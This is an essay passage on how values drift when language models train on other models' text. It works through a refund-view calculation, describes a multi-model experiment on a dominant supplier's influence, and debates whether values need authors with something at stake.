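A small calculation shows how a chain of models can move towards a point that no writer chose. Suppose in 60% of human-written texts about faulty kettles, the writer says the shop owes the buyer a refund. Each model starts with a bias, as if it had already seen four texts, only one of which expressed this view. Statisticians call this a Beta(1,3) prior, with an average of 25%.

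The model then sees 12 texts. If $k$ of them express the view, it will express the view in $(1+k)/16$ of its own texts. If the share in one generation is $s$, the average share in the next is

$$s' = \frac{1 + 12s}{16}$$

The share falls from 60% to 51%, 45%, 40%, 36% and 33% over five generations. The distance from 25% shrinks by a quarter each time, so the share tends towards 25%, the average of the prior, as in the chains of learners that Griffiths and Kalish studied. Each model reproduces the share in its training data with a slight shift towards the prior, so the view becomes less common without any model discarding it.

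Now suppose that human texts, 60% of which still express the view, make up a constant part of every sample:

| Human part of each sample | Long-run share expressing the view |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| One-tenth | 33% |
| One-quarter | 40% |
| Half | 46% |
| All | 51% |

Keeping a constant share of human text in the training data limits the drift, but models still express the view less often than people do. This is true even of a model trained only on human text, because its own bias also affects what it writes.

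The example exaggerates the bias's effect because it uses only 12 texts. With 1,200 texts, half of them human-written, the share would settle at 59.8%. But more data wouldn't correct some biases, such as the effect of a low sampling temperature.

### When one company's model writes most of the text

Commercial text generation is concentrated in a few companies. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an industry survey of US businesses in which three providers received 88% of spending on access to language models. If one company's model writes most of the text that other models learn from, those models might all come to resemble it.

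Liu and Han tested this with eight small open models. In each of five generations, all eight continued short pieces of human text, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of each on a shared pool of 2,100 continuations. The models supplied equal shares of the pool in some runs, and Microsoft's Phi-2 supplied 28, 50 or 90% of it in others. The researchers chose Phi-2 because its writing differed most from the others', which would make any shift towards it easy to see.

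The other models came no closer to Phi-2's writing at any other share of Phi-2 text than they did with equal shares. In every run, all eight models came to use fewer common words such as "the" and "of". With equal shares, the rate of these words fell from 211 to 78 per thousand. When Phi-2 supplied 90% of the text, the models changed in much the same direction but more slowly, and after five generations they were about two and a half generations behind the equal-share models. Phi-2 itself changed little in these runs, so the text it added to the pool still resembled text from an early generation.

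Having one model supply much of the text didn't always slow change in the other models. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote half of the pool, the others changed at least as fast as they did when every model wrote an equal share.

The common direction of the change came mostly from a software setting, not from what any supplier's text expressed. The sampling program penalised words that a text had already used, and texts repeat words like "the" most. When Liu and Han removed the penalty, the models used more of these words with each generation, though they also began to repeat themselves.

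Human text also slowed the change. Compared with the run in which Phi-2 wrote half of the pool, the models changed 20% less when a quarter of the pool was human text and 42% less when half was. Liu and Han ran each of these versions only once, for five generations. That may be too few generations to tell whether human text would eventually stop the drift, as it does in the refund example.

This study measured changes in style that were neither morally better nor worse, and a supplier's values could spread differently. Liu and Han also restarted every model from its original weights in each generation, so Phi-2's influence could not build up in the weights. They suggest that models might converge on a dominant supplier if each generation continued training from the previous one's weights.

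### Whether values need an author with something at stake

All of these effects depend on the content of the training text. Someone could object that this leaves out how people come to hold values. We learn honesty partly from people who lose something by being honest, such as a father who walks back to the shop to return extra change. The kettle's owner paid for the kettle and may have to defend her review if the shop disputes it, whereas a false review has no consequences for the shop's script. On this view, text from writers with nothing at stake could teach a model how people talk about values, but not the values themselves.

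A simple reply is that two corpora that match word for word train the same model. Suppose people who cared about what they wrote produced all of one corpus, and programs produced all of the other. The two models will answer every question the same way, so if one has learned honesty, so has the other.

The reply is right about what a model learns from a given corpus, and the experiments fit it. The AI systems in Tice and colleagues' stories were fictional and had nothing to lose, but the stories changed the models' choices. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a program that drew random numbers could pass on much of a teacher model's preference.

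A defender of the objection could still claim that the models differ in what their words express. Externalists think a name's reference depends on its history, and they could take a similar view of statements about values. The difference would be that only the first model's statements descend from people who meant them. But it would never show in either model's behavior.

Having something at stake doesn't guarantee good values either. The shop that advertised the Porsche part had money at stake, which may be why it claimed 35% more cooling area than any competitor. A volunteer who writes an encyclopedia article about that part has much less at stake and is probably a better source.

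### What the identical corpora leave out

The reply concerns two corpora that match exactly, but real human and machine-written corpora differ. Machine-written text tends to express a narrower range of views and can carry statistical traces of the model that wrote it. These differences can affect what a later model learns, and they exist partly because no person was trying to tell readers something through the machine-written text. A developer could reduce them with better prompts and more varied models.

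Making the two kinds of text change for the same reasons is harder. Suppose that in 2026 the refund view appears in 60% of owners' texts and 60% of scripts' texts, and that the two sets are otherwise identical. The next year, a popular kettle scalds several people. Owners become angrier, and 80% of their new texts call for refunds. The accidents don't affect the scripts, so their texts stay the same unless someone changes their prompts or models.

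In the refund example, the calculated share of later models' texts that express the view rises from 51% to 66% if the models train only on human text. If half of each sample is human text, the share eventually rises from 46% to 58%. In a chain that receives no human text, it stays at 25%, regardless of what happens to the people with the kettles.

The objection about stakes is stronger when it concerns which sentences get written. A model learns the same thing from identical sentences, whether or not an author with a stake wrote them. But people with something at stake notice when a product or a rule harms them, and they complain about it in writing. Values change partly through such complaints, and a model can learn about the change only if the complaints reach its training text.

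The contrast is a matter of degree. Machine-written text can reflect a real injury when someone asks a model to write a complaint about a scald, or when a reader picks the draft that matches what happened to her. Developers can update their instructions when they learn of a problem. Human text can also be slow to reflect new problems, as when fifty sites reprint the same press release. But a developer who compared the owners' texts with the script's in 2026 would have found no difference. Without knowing how each had been produced, the developer would have had no reason to expect one a year later.
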